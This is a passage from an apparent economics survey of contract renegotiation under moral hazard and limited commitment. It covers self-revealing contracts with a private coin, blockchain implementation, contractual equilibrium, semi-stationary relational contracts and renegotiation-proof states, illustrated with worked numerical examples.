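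The clause in that case banned only unwritten changes. For *The Demand for Immutable Contracts*, Davis (2006) searched legal databases and found no reported English or American case in which anyone had asked a court to enforce an outright ban on changes in a two-party contract. The general rule comes from cases about oral changes and from the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law. Courts now enforce some rules about the form of changes. Abbott (2018) reports in *Case Comment* that the UK Supreme Court upheld a clause requiring changes to be in writing and signed, and the statute in the New York State Senate's *Section 15-301* protects clauses that bar oral changes. Neither rule stops two parties who both want a change, because they can sign one.

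Schwartz and Sepe (2026), in *Deregulating Contracts*, report that courts still will not enforce a ban on renegotiation. Judges reason that people who agree to new terms are at least as well off as they were under the old ones. That is true when they renegotiate, but an agent who expects to renegotiate to a sure wage has no reason to work hard beforehand. Jolls (1997), in *Contracts as Bilateral Commitments*, argued that both parties can therefore gain from being held to their original contract.

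Davis proposed that parties could get around the rule by promising the gains from any change to a trust with too many beneficiaries to buy off. A single outsider would release the parties in return for a share of the gains. Davis found no sign that anyone uses this device and concluded that few firms want unchangeable contracts. Schwartz and Sepe think large firms often get around the rules on procedure by choosing prices and quantities that have the same effect. Similarly, the contracts discussed below do not forbid renegotiation, but they set pay so that proposing it costs the principal money.

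### Hiding what the principal learns

Economists first studied private messages in contracts where the principal hears from the agent and then acts as she likes. Helmut Bester and Roland Strausz showed in 2001 that the agent may have to lie some of the time, because a principal who learned everything would use it against him. Their *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and Noisy Communication* (2007) adds a device that garbles his report before it reaches her.

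Suppose a customer is equally likely to value a service at 10 or 6, and the seller wants to know which so that she can offer the right version. She has announced a price of 6 but can still raise it to 10, and she gains from doing so if she is more than 60 percent sure that his value is 10. A customer who expects this will not admit to a value of 10. Now suppose a device passes on his report correctly six times in ten and reverses it otherwise. A report of 10 then makes the seller only 60 percent sure, so she keeps the price at 6 and he can safely tell the truth. He could also garble the report himself by lying four times in ten, but he would do so only if he were indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and keeping him indifferent may cost the seller something.

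Laura Doval and Vasiliki Skreta showed in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (2022) that economists can study such problems by assuming that the agent reports truthfully to a device and that the principal learns only how likely each type of agent is. The Coase conjecture holds that the seller of a durable good, who is always tempted to cut the price for customers who have not yet bought, ends up charging little more than the lowest value any customer puts on the good. In *Smart Contracts and the Coase Conjecture* (2023), Thomas Brzustowski, Alkis Georgiadis-Harris and Balázs Szentes found that she can do better if the contract hides the buyer's messages from her, even if she can replace the contract in every period.

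In these models, the principal can cancel the old contract on her own. Renegotiation, by contrast, requires both parties to agree, so the agent keeps every option in the old contract until he accepts a new one. Attar and colleagues use this difference by adding options to the original contract that the agent will use only if the principal tries to renegotiate. These options resemble the menu items that an agent with several principals would pick only if one of them changed her offer.

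### A coin that only the agent sees

Take the example with logarithmic satisfaction, in which the second-best contract pays 2.117 after a success and 0.779 after a failure. Under Attar and colleagues' "self-revealing" contract, play runs as follows:

1. The parties sign a contract that lists three pay schemes.
2. The agent chooses his effort unseen.
3. The principal makes a new offer or does nothing.
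4. The agent privately reports either "status quo" or "renegotiation". The system that runs the contract then tosses a fair coin and shows the result to him alone.
5. He accepts or refuses the new offer, if there is one.
6. If he accepts, the old contract lapses and his report and the coin stay secret. Otherwise both become public, so that a court can check that the principal pays the right wage.

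| Report and coin | Satisfaction from the wage after success / failure | Wage after success / failure | Average wage bill if he worked hard | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo, either side | 0.75 / −0.25 | 2.117 / 0.779 | 1.782 | 0 |
| Renegotiation, heads | 0.25 / −0.75 | 1.284 / 0.472 | 1.081 | −0.5 |
| Renegotiation, tails | 1.25 / 0.25 | 3.490 / 1.284 | 2.939 | 0.5 |

The status quo scheme is the default, and the other two are counter-offers that lower or raise the agent's utility by 0.5 whatever the result of the work. Under each scheme, he gets the same payoff from hard and light work.

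Suppose the agent has worked hard and the principal offers the sure wage of 1.649, which would have replaced the plain gamble. If he reports "status quo", his payoff is 0 whether or not he accepts. If he reports "renegotiation" and sees heads, he accepts, because the sure wage gives him a payoff of 0 and the counter-offer gives him −0.5. If he sees tails, he refuses and gets 0.5. Reporting the offer therefore gives him 0.25 on average. The principal pays 1.649 half the time and 2.939 the other half, or about 2.29 on average, compared with 1.782 if she had offered nothing.

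She can make the attempt cheaper by offering a sure wage just above 1, which he would still accept after heads, but this costs her (1 + 2.939)/2, or about 1.97, on average. He would refuse a lower wage under any scheme. To get him to accept after tails as well, she would have to offer at least 2.718. Every offer he might accept therefore costs her more than 1.782, so she makes none. If a success is worth 4 to her and a failure nothing, she earns the full 1.218, compared with about 0.81 in Fudenberg and Tirole's equilibrium.

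The shift in satisfaction has to be large enough to deter renegotiation. With a shift of 0.1 instead of 0.5, she could offer a sure wage of about 1.49, which he would accept after heads, and pay 1.97 after tails. Her average cost would be 1.73, so she would gain by renegotiating.

### Why he would carry out the threat

Unlike the delegate in the bargaining game, who had to turn down money to carry out his threat, the agent here gains by carrying his out. The principal's offer protects him if the coin flip goes against him, and the original contract gives him the gain if it goes his way. The principal bears the cost and cannot escape it, because she has already signed and cannot withdraw the counter-offers without his consent.

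The players also never have to interpret an unexpected move. As in Fudenberg and Tirole's model, the principal's belief about the agent's effort follows from the agent's plan, and she never responds to his report or to the coin. The agent makes the last decision and knows everything that matters to him. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium therefore again needs no refinement.

Patrick Bolton observed in 1990 that preventing renegotiation requires the agent to know something the principal does not. In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, the agent's secret is his effort, so he must sometimes do light work. With the private coin, he can always work hard, because he gets a secret only if the principal offers to renegotiate.

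### Many continuations, one outcome

The contract in the table still has many continuation equilibria. If the principal makes no offer, the agent gets 0 whether they work hard or lightly, and whichever report they send. Any probability of hard work from 0 to 1 is therefore part of some continuation equilibrium.

Attar and colleagues remove these ties with small changes to the contract. For example, the default could give him satisfaction of 0.76 after a success and −0.28 after a failure, with the scheme for heads worth a further 0.06 less. Hard work then gives him 0 and light work −0.02. Reporting "renegotiation" when there is no offer gives him −0.03 on average, so he never does it. The principal would lose money on any offer he might accept, whatever she believes about his effort and however he settles any remaining ties. The only continuation equilibrium outcome is hard work without renegotiation,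 which costs her 1.793 instead of 1.782.

With smaller changes, the principal can get as close to 1.782 as she likes. No equilibrium of the whole game can leave her with less than the second best, because she could do better by offering one of these contracts. She cannot get more than the second best, and only one combination of effort and pay gives her that amount. Every equilibrium therefore has the same outcome, and the economist does not need to assume that the agent settles ties in her favour. The changed contract also withstands renegotiation by a standard like strong robustness for competing principals, since no new offer would benefit her under any reply the agent might rationally make.

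### Why an ordinary lottery fails

The agent has to see the result of the coin toss before he answers the offer. If the contract instead set his pay by a coin toss after he answered, he would compare the sure wage of 1.649 with a lottery that gives him 0 on average, and a slightly higher wage would persuade him to give up the lottery. The principal would pay about 1.65 every time. Attar and colleagues prove that adding lotteries of this kind leaves Fudenberg and Tirole's outcome unchanged. Their proof uses Hector Chade and Edward Schlee's result that a monopoly insurer's best offer never involves a lottery.

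If the coin works as in the table, the principal must not see it either. If she could, she could offer slightly more than 1.649 after tails and make no offer after heads. The agent would then get slightly more than 0 on average by reporting "status quo" and accepting the offer after tails, compared with 0 by reporting "renegotiation". The principal would pay 1.782 after heads and about 1.65 after tails, or 1.72 on average, so the offer would be worth making.

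### Offers on top of the old contract

Instead of replacing the old contract, the principal could offer a supplement that depends on what the old contract pays. In the example, if the agent had received the default wages, he would give back 0.468 after a success or receive 0.870 after a failure, and he would get a tiny bonus either way. Together, the two contracts would give him a sure wage of about 1.649. If he reported "renegotiation", he would lose the supplement and be left with a lottery worth 0. He would therefore report "status quo" and accept, and the principal would save about 0.13.

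Attar and colleagues describe a repair in which the wage after a failure does not depend on the agent's report or the coin toss, so only the wage after a success varies. The principal then cannot tell from the wage after a failure whether the agent reported her offer, so she cannot withhold the extra 0.870 from an agent who did. They state that the repair works for agents with constant relative risk aversion, but they only outline it, so it is less firmly established than the main result.

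### Endless rounds and limits on pay

Attar and colleagues also allow renegotiation without a fixed last round, following a model by Bruno Strulovici. The talks may end in any round, and the last contract the agent accepted then takes effect. The counter-offers become sure wages, which leave no risk to renegotiate away. In the example, wages of 0.30 after heads and 3.32 after tails would be enough, since they cost her 1.81 on average. A hard worker would get −0.5 on average from this lottery, so he has no reason to trigger it unless she makes an offer.

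The principal can now make another offer after a refusal, so it matters what she infers from one. If the agent turns down a tempting offer, she can infer that the coin came up tails and he already has the high sure wage, so she has nothing to gain by trying again. Attar and colleagues give her the same belief after he refuses an offer too poor to be worth reporting, even though his plan in that case is to keep the default. This odd belief makes little difference, because if she believed he had followed his plan, she would be where she started and would again offer nothing. For endless rounds, Attar and colleagues prove only that the second best is an equilibrium outcome, not that it is the only one.

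The punishment may also require wages that the law or the agent's wealth rules out. In the first wage example, a wage of *w* gives the agent satisfaction √*w*, and the contract pays 6.25 after a success and 0.25 after a failure. The principal cannot lower his satisfaction by more than 0.5 without a negative wage after a failure. With a fair coin and a shift of 0.5, her best offer costs 4.63 on average, less than the 4.75 she pays without renegotiating, so the threat does not deter her from renegotiating.

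The solution is to randomize the counter-offer. For example, it could pay 16 after a success and 4 after a failure with probability 1/4, and otherwise pay 4 after a success and 0 after a failure. On average, the agent is as well off as under the default, but the principal's best offer now costs her 4.94. The threat works only if she could pay the higher wages, which average 13 for a hard worker.

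Attar and colleagues claim that a similar contract works when the agent makes the new offer, as in Ma's model, with the principal receiving the private signal. They also suggest that a government could use such a contract to avoid the failure that Netzer and Scheuer described, but it would first have to bind itself, which Netzer and Scheuer's government cannot do.

### Running the contract without a go-between

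The principal must not learn the agent's report while she can still make an offer, but a court must be able to verify it later. A trusted go-between could keep the report secret, but the parties might bribe or pressure him. Attar and colleagues instead propose a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain (a shared public ledger). The agent combines his report with a random string and runs both through a hash function, which turns them into a code that nobody can practically reverse. He records the code on the ledger and later publishes the report and the string, so anyone can check that they produce the same code.

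Cryptography can also hide the contract itself. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) outlines a scheme in which a principal commits to a wage contract without showing it to the agent, and proves to him which level of effort is best for him under that contract.

A blockchain program cannot easily show the result of a coin flip to only one person, so Attar and colleagues make the result public and let the agent choose among three secret messages. One keeps the default, one makes heads favour him, and one makes tails favour him. The principal sees the result but does not know which side favours the agent. In the logarithmic example, any offer that the agent reports costs the principal at least 1.86 on average.

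Attar and colleagues publish a short program that they describe as a proof of concept. It bases the coin on the time recorded by the blockchain, sets no money aside and relies on the threat of a lawsuit to make the principal report the result honestly. It also tosses the coin only after she has reported the result, and it treats the agent's failure to reveal his message as acceptance of a new offer. The agent could therefore wait to see how the work turned out, then keep the high wage after a success and take the sure wage after a failure. In the model, he has to answer before the result is known, so a working version would have to toss the coin and record his answer before then.

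The court does not need to check when the agent sent his report. Attar and colleagues show that if he may report only once but can choose when, he will report after seeing the principal's offer and before answering it. If he were expected to report earlier, she could tailor her offer to what he was likely to have reported.

### Could the parties undo the secrecy?

The parties could agree to delete the agent's right to send a report, like any other term. But a proposal to delete it is itself a new offer, and he can secretly report it before he answers. The principal might try to prevent this by demanding an answer on the spot. *Mediated Renegotiation* (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz) pointed in its 2025 version to the law on duress, which protects a party's chance to seek advice before signing new terms. The 2026 version relies instead on the need for mutual consent. The principal cannot remove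 the agent's right to report without his agreement, and she cannot tell whether he has already used it.

Voluntary disclosure is a more serious threat. Attar and colleagues rule out offers that depend on the agent's report, because the report never becomes public if he accepts a new contract. But in the blockchain version, he holds the random string and can prove his message to the principal whenever he likes. She could offer a sure wage slightly above 1.649 if he proves he kept the default. Accepting would give him a little more than 0. Either counter-offer lottery would give him 0 on average, because he could no longer fall back on her offer if he lost. He would therefore accept, and she would save about 0.13. An agent who foresaw this would not work hard.

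The secrecy therefore has to bind both the principal and the agent, who must be unable to prove what he reported even if he wants to. Designers of electronic voting systems face the same difficulty, because a voter who can prove how he voted can sell his vote.

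## Renegotiation without a last round: what counts as an agreement (from 2013)

The contracts of Attar and colleagues deter new offers by making them expensive. Without such contracts, people who keep dealing with each other can always renegotiate their terms, including the threats that enforce them.

Suppose two partners each decide every month whether to work or to coast. If both work, each earns 1, and if both coast, each earns 0. If only one works, he loses 1 and the other gains 2. They can keep each other working by threatening to coast forever once anyone has coasted. These plans are subgame perfect if a payoff next month is worth at least half as much as the same payoff today. But once someone has coasted, carrying out the threat would leave both partners earning 0 from then on, so both would gain by agreeing to go back to work. If they expect to make that agreement, the threat gives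 neither of them a reason to work.

In 1989, Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin, among others, proposed a consistency test. After any history, the players should not both prefer another continuation from the same equilibrium to the one they planned. Coasting forever fails this test, but a one-month punishment passes it. The offender works alone that month while his partner coasts, and then both work again. The partner earns 2 during the punishment, so he does not want to cancel it. The offender loses 1, but refusing would only delay the punishment by a month, so he accepts it if he is patient enough.

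Miller and Watson, in *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, object that such tests leave no room for disagreement. Under these tests, players behave the same way whether or not they have reached a deal, so they have nothing to bargain over, and bargaining power cannot matter. But real negotiators often do badly until they settle, as when workers strike or firms lock them out.

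### Giving words an effect

Subgame perfection doesn't help, because it lets players ignore any proposal. In the battle of the sexes again, but with both players now choosing simultaneously, matching on L still gives player 1 a payoff of 2 and player 2 a payoff of 1, matching on R does the reverse, and a mismatch gives both 0. There is also an equilibrium in which each picks their favourite with probability 2/3. They often mismatch, so each gets only 2/3 on average.

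Before the players choose their actions, player 1 may propose how to play and a sum that one will pay the other. If player 2 accepts, they make the payment. Subgame perfection does not require them to play as proposed, so they may ignore the proposal and keep failing to coordinate. Their total payoff is then 4/3, although they could have had 3.

One remedy is a rule that the players carry out any proposal player 2 has accepted, provided that nobody would gain by departing from it. Player 1 can then be sure of getting almost 1. Player 2 can never get more than 2 by refusing, so player 2 will accept an offer worth slightly more than 2, which leaves player 1 with the rest of the total payoff of 3. Missing each other gives player 1 only 2/3, so it is no longer an equilibrium outcome.

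But player 2 may still end up with anything from 2/3 to 2, because play after a refusal can depend on the offer refused. Suppose both players expect to match on R if player 2 refuses an offer worth less than 1.8, and to fail to match if player 2 refuses any other offer. Player 1 must then offer 1.8. Another rule removes this possibility by requiring the players to do the same thing after every refusal.

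| Rules | What player 2 can get | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | Anything from 2/3 to 7/3 | 3, or 4/3 if they ignore the talk |
| They carry out accepted proposals | Anything from 2/3 to 2 | 3 |
| They also play the same way after every refusal | 2/3, 1 or 2 | 3 |

The three values in the last row correspond to the three ways of playing without a deal. Player 1 offers player 2 exactly what a refusal would bring and keeps the rest. Now let a draw decide who makes the offer, with player *i* chosen with probability π*ᵢ*, and let play after a refusal be the same whoever made it. If disagreement would give the players *d*₁ and *d*₂, player *i* gets on average

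*dᵢ* + π*ᵢ*(3 − *d*₁ − *d*₂).

If they would otherwise miss each other, the deal is worth 5/3 more to the pair than disagreement. Each gets 1.5 if both are equally likely to make the offer. If player 1 makes the offer four times in five, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1. The probability of making the offer thus measures bargaining power. The rules do not determine what the players would do without a deal, which has to come from an earlier agreement or from custom.

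Joel Watson and David Miller built these rules into a solution concept, contractual equilibrium, in two papers of 2013. Watson's covers relationships with a last period, and their joint paper covers repeated games. Miller and Watson (2023), in *An Active-Contracting Perspective on Equilibrium Selection in Relational Contracts*, state it as three axioms:

- Internal agreement consistency: if one player proposes payoffs that their equilibrium would deliver after some other history, and the other accepts, they carry on as if that history had occurred.
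- No-fault disagreement: play after a refusal does not depend on who made the offer, what it was, or what money the players handed over anyway.
- Pareto external agreement consistency: if they agree on payoffs that no equilibrium satisfying the other two axioms can improve on for both, they switch to an equilibrium that delivers them.

The axioms matter even in models that seem to specify the bargaining in detail. In a well-known 2003 model by Jonathan Levin, an employer makes a worker a take-it-or-leave-it offer every period, which seems to give the employer all the bargaining power. Miller and Watson show that the subgame perfect payoffs would be the same if the worker made the offers, or if nobody did. Levin and most later authors assume that the parties reach an equilibrium that is best for them jointly. Miller and Watson think that under this assumption the economist chooses the equilibrium,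 and the parties only announce it in their offers.

### When bargaining power decides whether anyone works

Contractual equilibrium can give a quite different prediction. Suppose that each month a worker can make an effort that lowers his payoff by 1 and raises his manager's by 4. Courts enforce nothing, so all pay is voluntary. Both value a payoff next month half as much as one today, and the worker makes the offer one time in three.

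If the worker did his job last month, both expect him to do nothing this month unless they reach a deal. The deal is worth 3 to the pair. His share is 1 and his effort costs him 1, so his wage is 2. If he shirked last month, both expect him to work this month even without a deal, because that is how he regains his good standing. They then have nothing to bargain over, and he gets no wage. He is just willing to work, because his good standing is worth 1 to him in today's terms, the same as the cost of his effort. For the same reason, he is just willing to work when he is already in good standing.

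If he made the offer less than a third of the time, his share would be too small and he would never work. If the manager made all the offers, his share would be zero no matter how patient they were. Subgame perfection allows hard work in this example no matter who makes the offers.

Equal bargaining power can also make cooperation harder to sustain. Suppose two people could earn a total of 2 by cooperating, and a single round has two equilibria in which they fail to cooperate. One gives each of them 0 and the other gives each 0.4. With equal bargaining power, each ends up with 1 whichever equilibrium they bargain from, so neither equilibrium can serve as a reward or a punishment. If player 1 makes three-quarters of the offers, player 1 gets 1.5 when they bargain from the first equilibrium and 1.3 when they bargain from the second. That difference can give both players a reason to cooperate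 if they are patient enough. Miller and Watson found this effect in a symmetric game of their own and conjecture that total payoffs in such games are highest when one side has all the bargaining power. Their draft sketches a proof but does not complete it.

For two-player games with finitely many actions and money transfers, Miller and Watson prove that a contractual equilibrium exists however impatient the players are, and that all such equilibria give the same total payoff. Earlier proofs of existence for renegotiation-proof equilibria applied only when the players were patient enough.

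### Harsh terms that never take effect

Watson, Miller and Olsen (2020), in *Relational Contracting, Negotiation, and External Enforcement*, add contracts that a court can enforce for years ahead. In their main example, with payoffs and costs scaled up by 100, a worker's effort costs him 25 and brings the firm 100. The firm cannot see effort, but it can buy monitoring that catches a shirker with probability μ and costs 75μ a month. A court can enforce the level of monitoring but cannot check its results. The two sides have equal bargaining power, and a payoff next month is worth three-quarters of the same payoff today.

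The worker saves 25 by shirking, so getting caught must cost him at least 25/μ. Losing one dollar a month from next month on is equivalent to losing three dollars today, so the gap between his monthly payoffs in good and bad standing must be at least 25/(3μ).

If the level of monitoring can never change, the lowest that works is about 53 percent. A worker in good standing gets half of the 75 that his effort adds, or 37.5. A worker in bad standing needs a reason to work even while he and the employer disagree, and because the monitoring often misses shirking, giving him one leaves him with about 21.9. The gap between the two payoffs is about 15.6, which is just large enough. Monitoring costs 40, which leaves the pair 35 a month.

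They can do better with a contract that sets monitoring at 22 percent this month and 100 percent from next month on. When next month comes, they replace it with the same contract, so that monitoring is again 22 percent for the current month. Full monitoring would apply only if the talks failed, and it changes what each side has to gain from the talks:

| Monthly figures | Worker in good standing | Worker in bad standing |
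|---|---|---|
| Would he work without a deal? | No | Yes |
| Total without a deal | −75 | 0 |
| Total with a deal | 58.3 | 58.3 |
| Worker's payoff after the deal | 66.7 | 29.2 |

The gap is now 37.5 instead of 15.6, so the pair need not catch shirkers as often, and monitoring costs them only 16.7 a month. Watson and colleagues call such a contract semi-stationary, because its terms are the same for every future period but different for the current one. They compare it to organisations that have strict rules on attendance and procedure but whose managers routinely let people bend them.

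They prove that a semi-stationary contract is optimal in two settings, provided that the optimisation problems defining it have solutions. In one, courts can verify nothing that happens at work, as in the example. In the other, the contract can make payments depend on everything that courts can verify. A semi-stationary contract need not be optimal if courts can verify the result of the monitoring but the contract cannot make payments depend on it. The pair may then do better with a contract in which the future level of monitoring depends on that result.

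The theory seems to predict that people renegotiate every month, but few do. Watson and colleagues suggest that a clause renewing the mild terms by mutual consent would have the same effect as monthly renegotiation. They also show that, under the conditions of their theorems, better enforcement never makes the parties jointly worse off. In some earlier models it could, but those models assumed that the parties abandon all informal cooperation after one breach instead of negotiating to restore it.

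### Punishments nobody wants to cancel

Kostadinov (2021), in *Renegotiation of long-term contracts as part of an implicit agreement*, reached a similar contract under different assumptions. The agent dislikes risk, which Watson and colleagues rule out, and the principal makes every offer. Each month she proposes a contract, and the agent accepts it, keeps the old one or leaves for good. Both see his effort, but a court sees only whether the work succeeded, so the contract can tie his salary to success but not to effort. After the work is done, she may add a bonus.

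In the earlier example with logarithmic satisfaction, hard work costs the agent 0.5 and succeeds three times in four. Ideally, he works hard and receives a sure 1.649. The principal could pay this as a bonus whenever she sees that he has worked hard, but no court would make her pay it. Suppose also that she values next month's money at only half of today's.

Kostadinov's solution is a contract that promises no salary this month and a wildly uneven one next month, which the parties intend to replace before it applies. Let next month's salary be 100 after a success and 0.0000074 after a failure. If the agent kept these terms and expected no bonus, he would get

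¾ ln 100 + ¼ ln 0.0000074 − 0.5 = 0,

the same as from leaving. But if he expected a bonus of just 0.05 after a failure, keeping them would be worth about 2.2 to him, because a little money means a great deal to someone who would otherwise have almost nothing. The principal is willing to pay this small bonus, since otherwise the agent would stop trusting her bonuses and she would have to motivate him with risky pay, which costs her more.

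The same contract therefore has one continuation equilibrium that is bad for the agent and another that is bad for the principal, and the players choose between them according to who misbehaved. If the principal withholds the 1.649 she owes, they move to the one that is bad for her, in which the agent can count on the 0.05. She must then offer him 2.2 to give up the old terms. Even if she spreads the cost over later months as cheaply as possible, it comes to at least 6.4, or 3.2 in today's terms, nearly twice what she saved. If the agent shirks, he gets neither salary nor bonus this month, and next month his old contract is worth nothing extra to him.

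Raising the salary promised after success can make the principal's punishment arbitrarily harsh. Kostadinov proves that the parties can therefore reach the ideal arrangement however impatient they are, as long as the contract is allowed to promise high enough salaries. If they are impatient enough, they cannot reach it without renegotiating along the way. A contract they meant to carry out could not contain such lopsided terms.

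This raises the problem of the partners who coast for ever. If keeping the old contract were bad for both, they would replace it with a balanced one regardless of who had misbehaved, and the threat would no longer deter either of them. Here each punishment falls on only one player. The players move one at a time, so they need to deter only the last one who deviated. If the punishment wastes anything, they can switch to an efficient continuation that leaves the offender just as badly off and gives the whole gain to the other player. The offender's incentives stay the same, and the other player would not agree to anything milder for the offender.

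Kostadinov uses this argument to show that the equilibria can meet Levin's condition of strong optimality, which requires efficient play from the start of every period, even after a deviation. The proof in this model also assumes that extra income eventually adds almost nothing to the agent's satisfaction. The equilibrium that is best for the principal can also satisfy versions of the three axioms of contractual equilibrium.

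The principal in this model makes every offer and still gets hard work, whereas the manager in the simple repeated game would have got none. The agent's dislike of risk explains the difference. When both sides value money equally at all times, a bonus during a disagreement only moves money between them. Here a bonus of 0.05 raises the agent's payoff after a refusal from 0 to 2.2.

The result is fragile because it requires an agent with no savings or other income. Otherwise, a failure would not leave him destitute and the small bonus would matter little. The principal must also be bound to pay 100 for a success that is worth 4 to her. Kostadinov therefore considers a principal who can close the firm before paying. She can always secure her payoff from closing, which limits how severely she can be punished. The ideal arrangement then generally cannot be achieved, but uneven future terms still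 provide the harshest possible punishment, and renegotiation can still be necessary to reach the best achievable outcome.

### Private information and endless offers

In all these models, both sides know what has happened. If a seller does not know how much a buyer values her product, she learns something about him from each deal he accepts, and she may want to use it in the next offer.

Suppose quality *q* costs the seller *q*²/2 and is worth θ*q* to the buyer, where θ is equally likely to be 2 or 3. The efficient quality is 2 for type 2 and 3 for type 3. A seller who could commit not to renegotiate would sell type 2 a quality of only 1, so that she could charge type 3 more for the higher quality. But once a buyer has chosen the lower quality, she knows he is type 2. She can then sell him another unit of quality for up to 2, and it costs her only 1.5. A type 3 buyer who foresees this will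 also choose the lower quality and wait for the upgrade.

A deadline would solve her problem. If she had ten chances to make an offer, she could skip the first nine and make the offer she wanted in the last round. Without a deadline, there is no last round from which to reason backwards, and the outcome of today's offer depends on which offers will follow.

Gretschko and Wambach, in *Contract Design with Limited Commitment*, therefore look for the points at which the talks could come to rest. They call the signed contract together with the seller's belief about the buyer a "state", and a state is renegotiation-proof if she would make no further offer there. Whether she would depends on which other states are resting points, so they define the whole set at once by two conditions:

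- Internal consistency: from a state in the set, no offer leads to other states in the set that are better for the seller.
- External consistency: from any state at all, some offer leads to states in the set.

Together, external and internal consistency give the seller no reason to make a new offer at a resting point. If she made one, external consistency means that she would go on until she reached the set again, and internal consistency means that she would be no better off there. Gretschko and Wambach (2016) showed how such resting points arise in a PBE of the game with offers.

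In the example, if both types buy a quality of 2, the seller would still want to renegotiate. She can offer another unit of quality, which costs her 2.5, for just under 3, and only a buyer of type 3 would accept. Gretschko and Wambach found that, with a limited number of types, only efficient contracts survive renegotiation if the buyer's type affects his own payoff but not the seller's cost. If it also affects her cost, as a customer's risk does in insurance, inefficient contracts can survive, much as in Poitevin and Beaudry's model.

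The result changes if θ can be any number between 2 and 3. To sell every buyer his efficient quality, the seller must offer finely graded upgrades. A buyer of type 2.4 stops at a quality of 2.4 only if the price of further quality is 2.4 per unit, which is also her cost of making it. She earns nothing on the upgrades, so she has no reason to offer them, and a contract that sells everyone a quality of 2 can be a resting point.

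A quality of 2 can be a resting point only if finely graded upgrades are the only other resting point the seller can reach. She would earn 0.125 from every buyer who paid 1.25 to move up to a quality of 2.5, so if the talks could come to rest at 2.5, they could not rest at 2. Whether a state is a resting point thus depends on which other states the players treat as final.

Gretschko and Wambach find that the seller's best set of contracts sorts buyers into groups, each with one quality that is efficient for the lowest type in the group and too low for the rest. With full commitment, every type would get a different quality, and only the highest would get an efficient one. They also apply the method to the Coase conjecture and find that the seller can charge no more than the lowest buyer's value if every buyer values the good at more than its cost, but can charge the monopoly price if some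 value it at less. Hannu Vartiainen had used closely related conditions in 2013 but also required the seller's strategy to be stationary, and found that she would sell at cost when some buyers value the good at less than its cost.

In 2017, Bruno Strulovici specified an endless sequence of bargaining rounds with some friction, rather than imposing conditions on the outcome, and studied what happens as the friction disappears. According to Gretschko and Wambach, every PBE then leads to efficient contracts that separate the types, if the number of types is finite and the seller's cost does not depend on them. This supports their own result for that case without relying on any choice among equilibria. It does not extend to a continuum of types, where they find that inefficient contracts can last. The difference between ten types and infinitely many is hard to observe in a real market. If the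 types in the example were 0.1 apart, the seller would earn only 0.05 by raising the highest type's quality from 2 to 3, and any small cost of making another offer could stop her.

### Rules about play and rules about beliefs

The intuitive criterion and Ma's condition limit what a player may infer from an unexpected offer, while the conditions of Miller and Watson, Kostadinov, and Gretschko and Wambach limit which continuations may follow such an offer. Which kind of condition is needed depends mainly on who makes the offers and what they know.

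When neither side has private information, the only question after an offer is what the players will do next. Rules about play are then enough, but they assume that the players share an understanding of what counts as a deal and keep to it. The most doubtful assumption is no-fault disagreement, which excludes people who behave differently after an insulting offer than after a fair one. In the battle of the sexes, only this assumption rules out player 2 holding out for 1.8. If people commonly react differently to insulting offers, the formula for dividing the surplus is wrong, and so are the predictions about effort that rest on it.

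When the uninformed side makes every offer, as the seller does in Gretschko and Wambach's model, her beliefs matter but come mostly from Bayes' rule, because she learns from which of her terms the buyer chooses. Gretschko and Wambach can therefore include her belief in the description of a state and still impose conditions only on the set of states. The conditions assume that buyer and seller both know which states are final, although more than one set of states may satisfy them.

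Rules about beliefs are needed when the informed side can propose terms. They assume that the receiver treats a surprising offer as deliberate and knows what each type would gain from it. They do little to determine which continuation follows once the receiver has formed a belief, which matters if the talks can continue. A principal who concludes that an offer came from a hard worker must still decide whether to accept it or make a counteroffer, and the agent's choice of offer depends on which she will do. Even the self-revealing contracts needed an assumption about beliefs once the talks had no last round.
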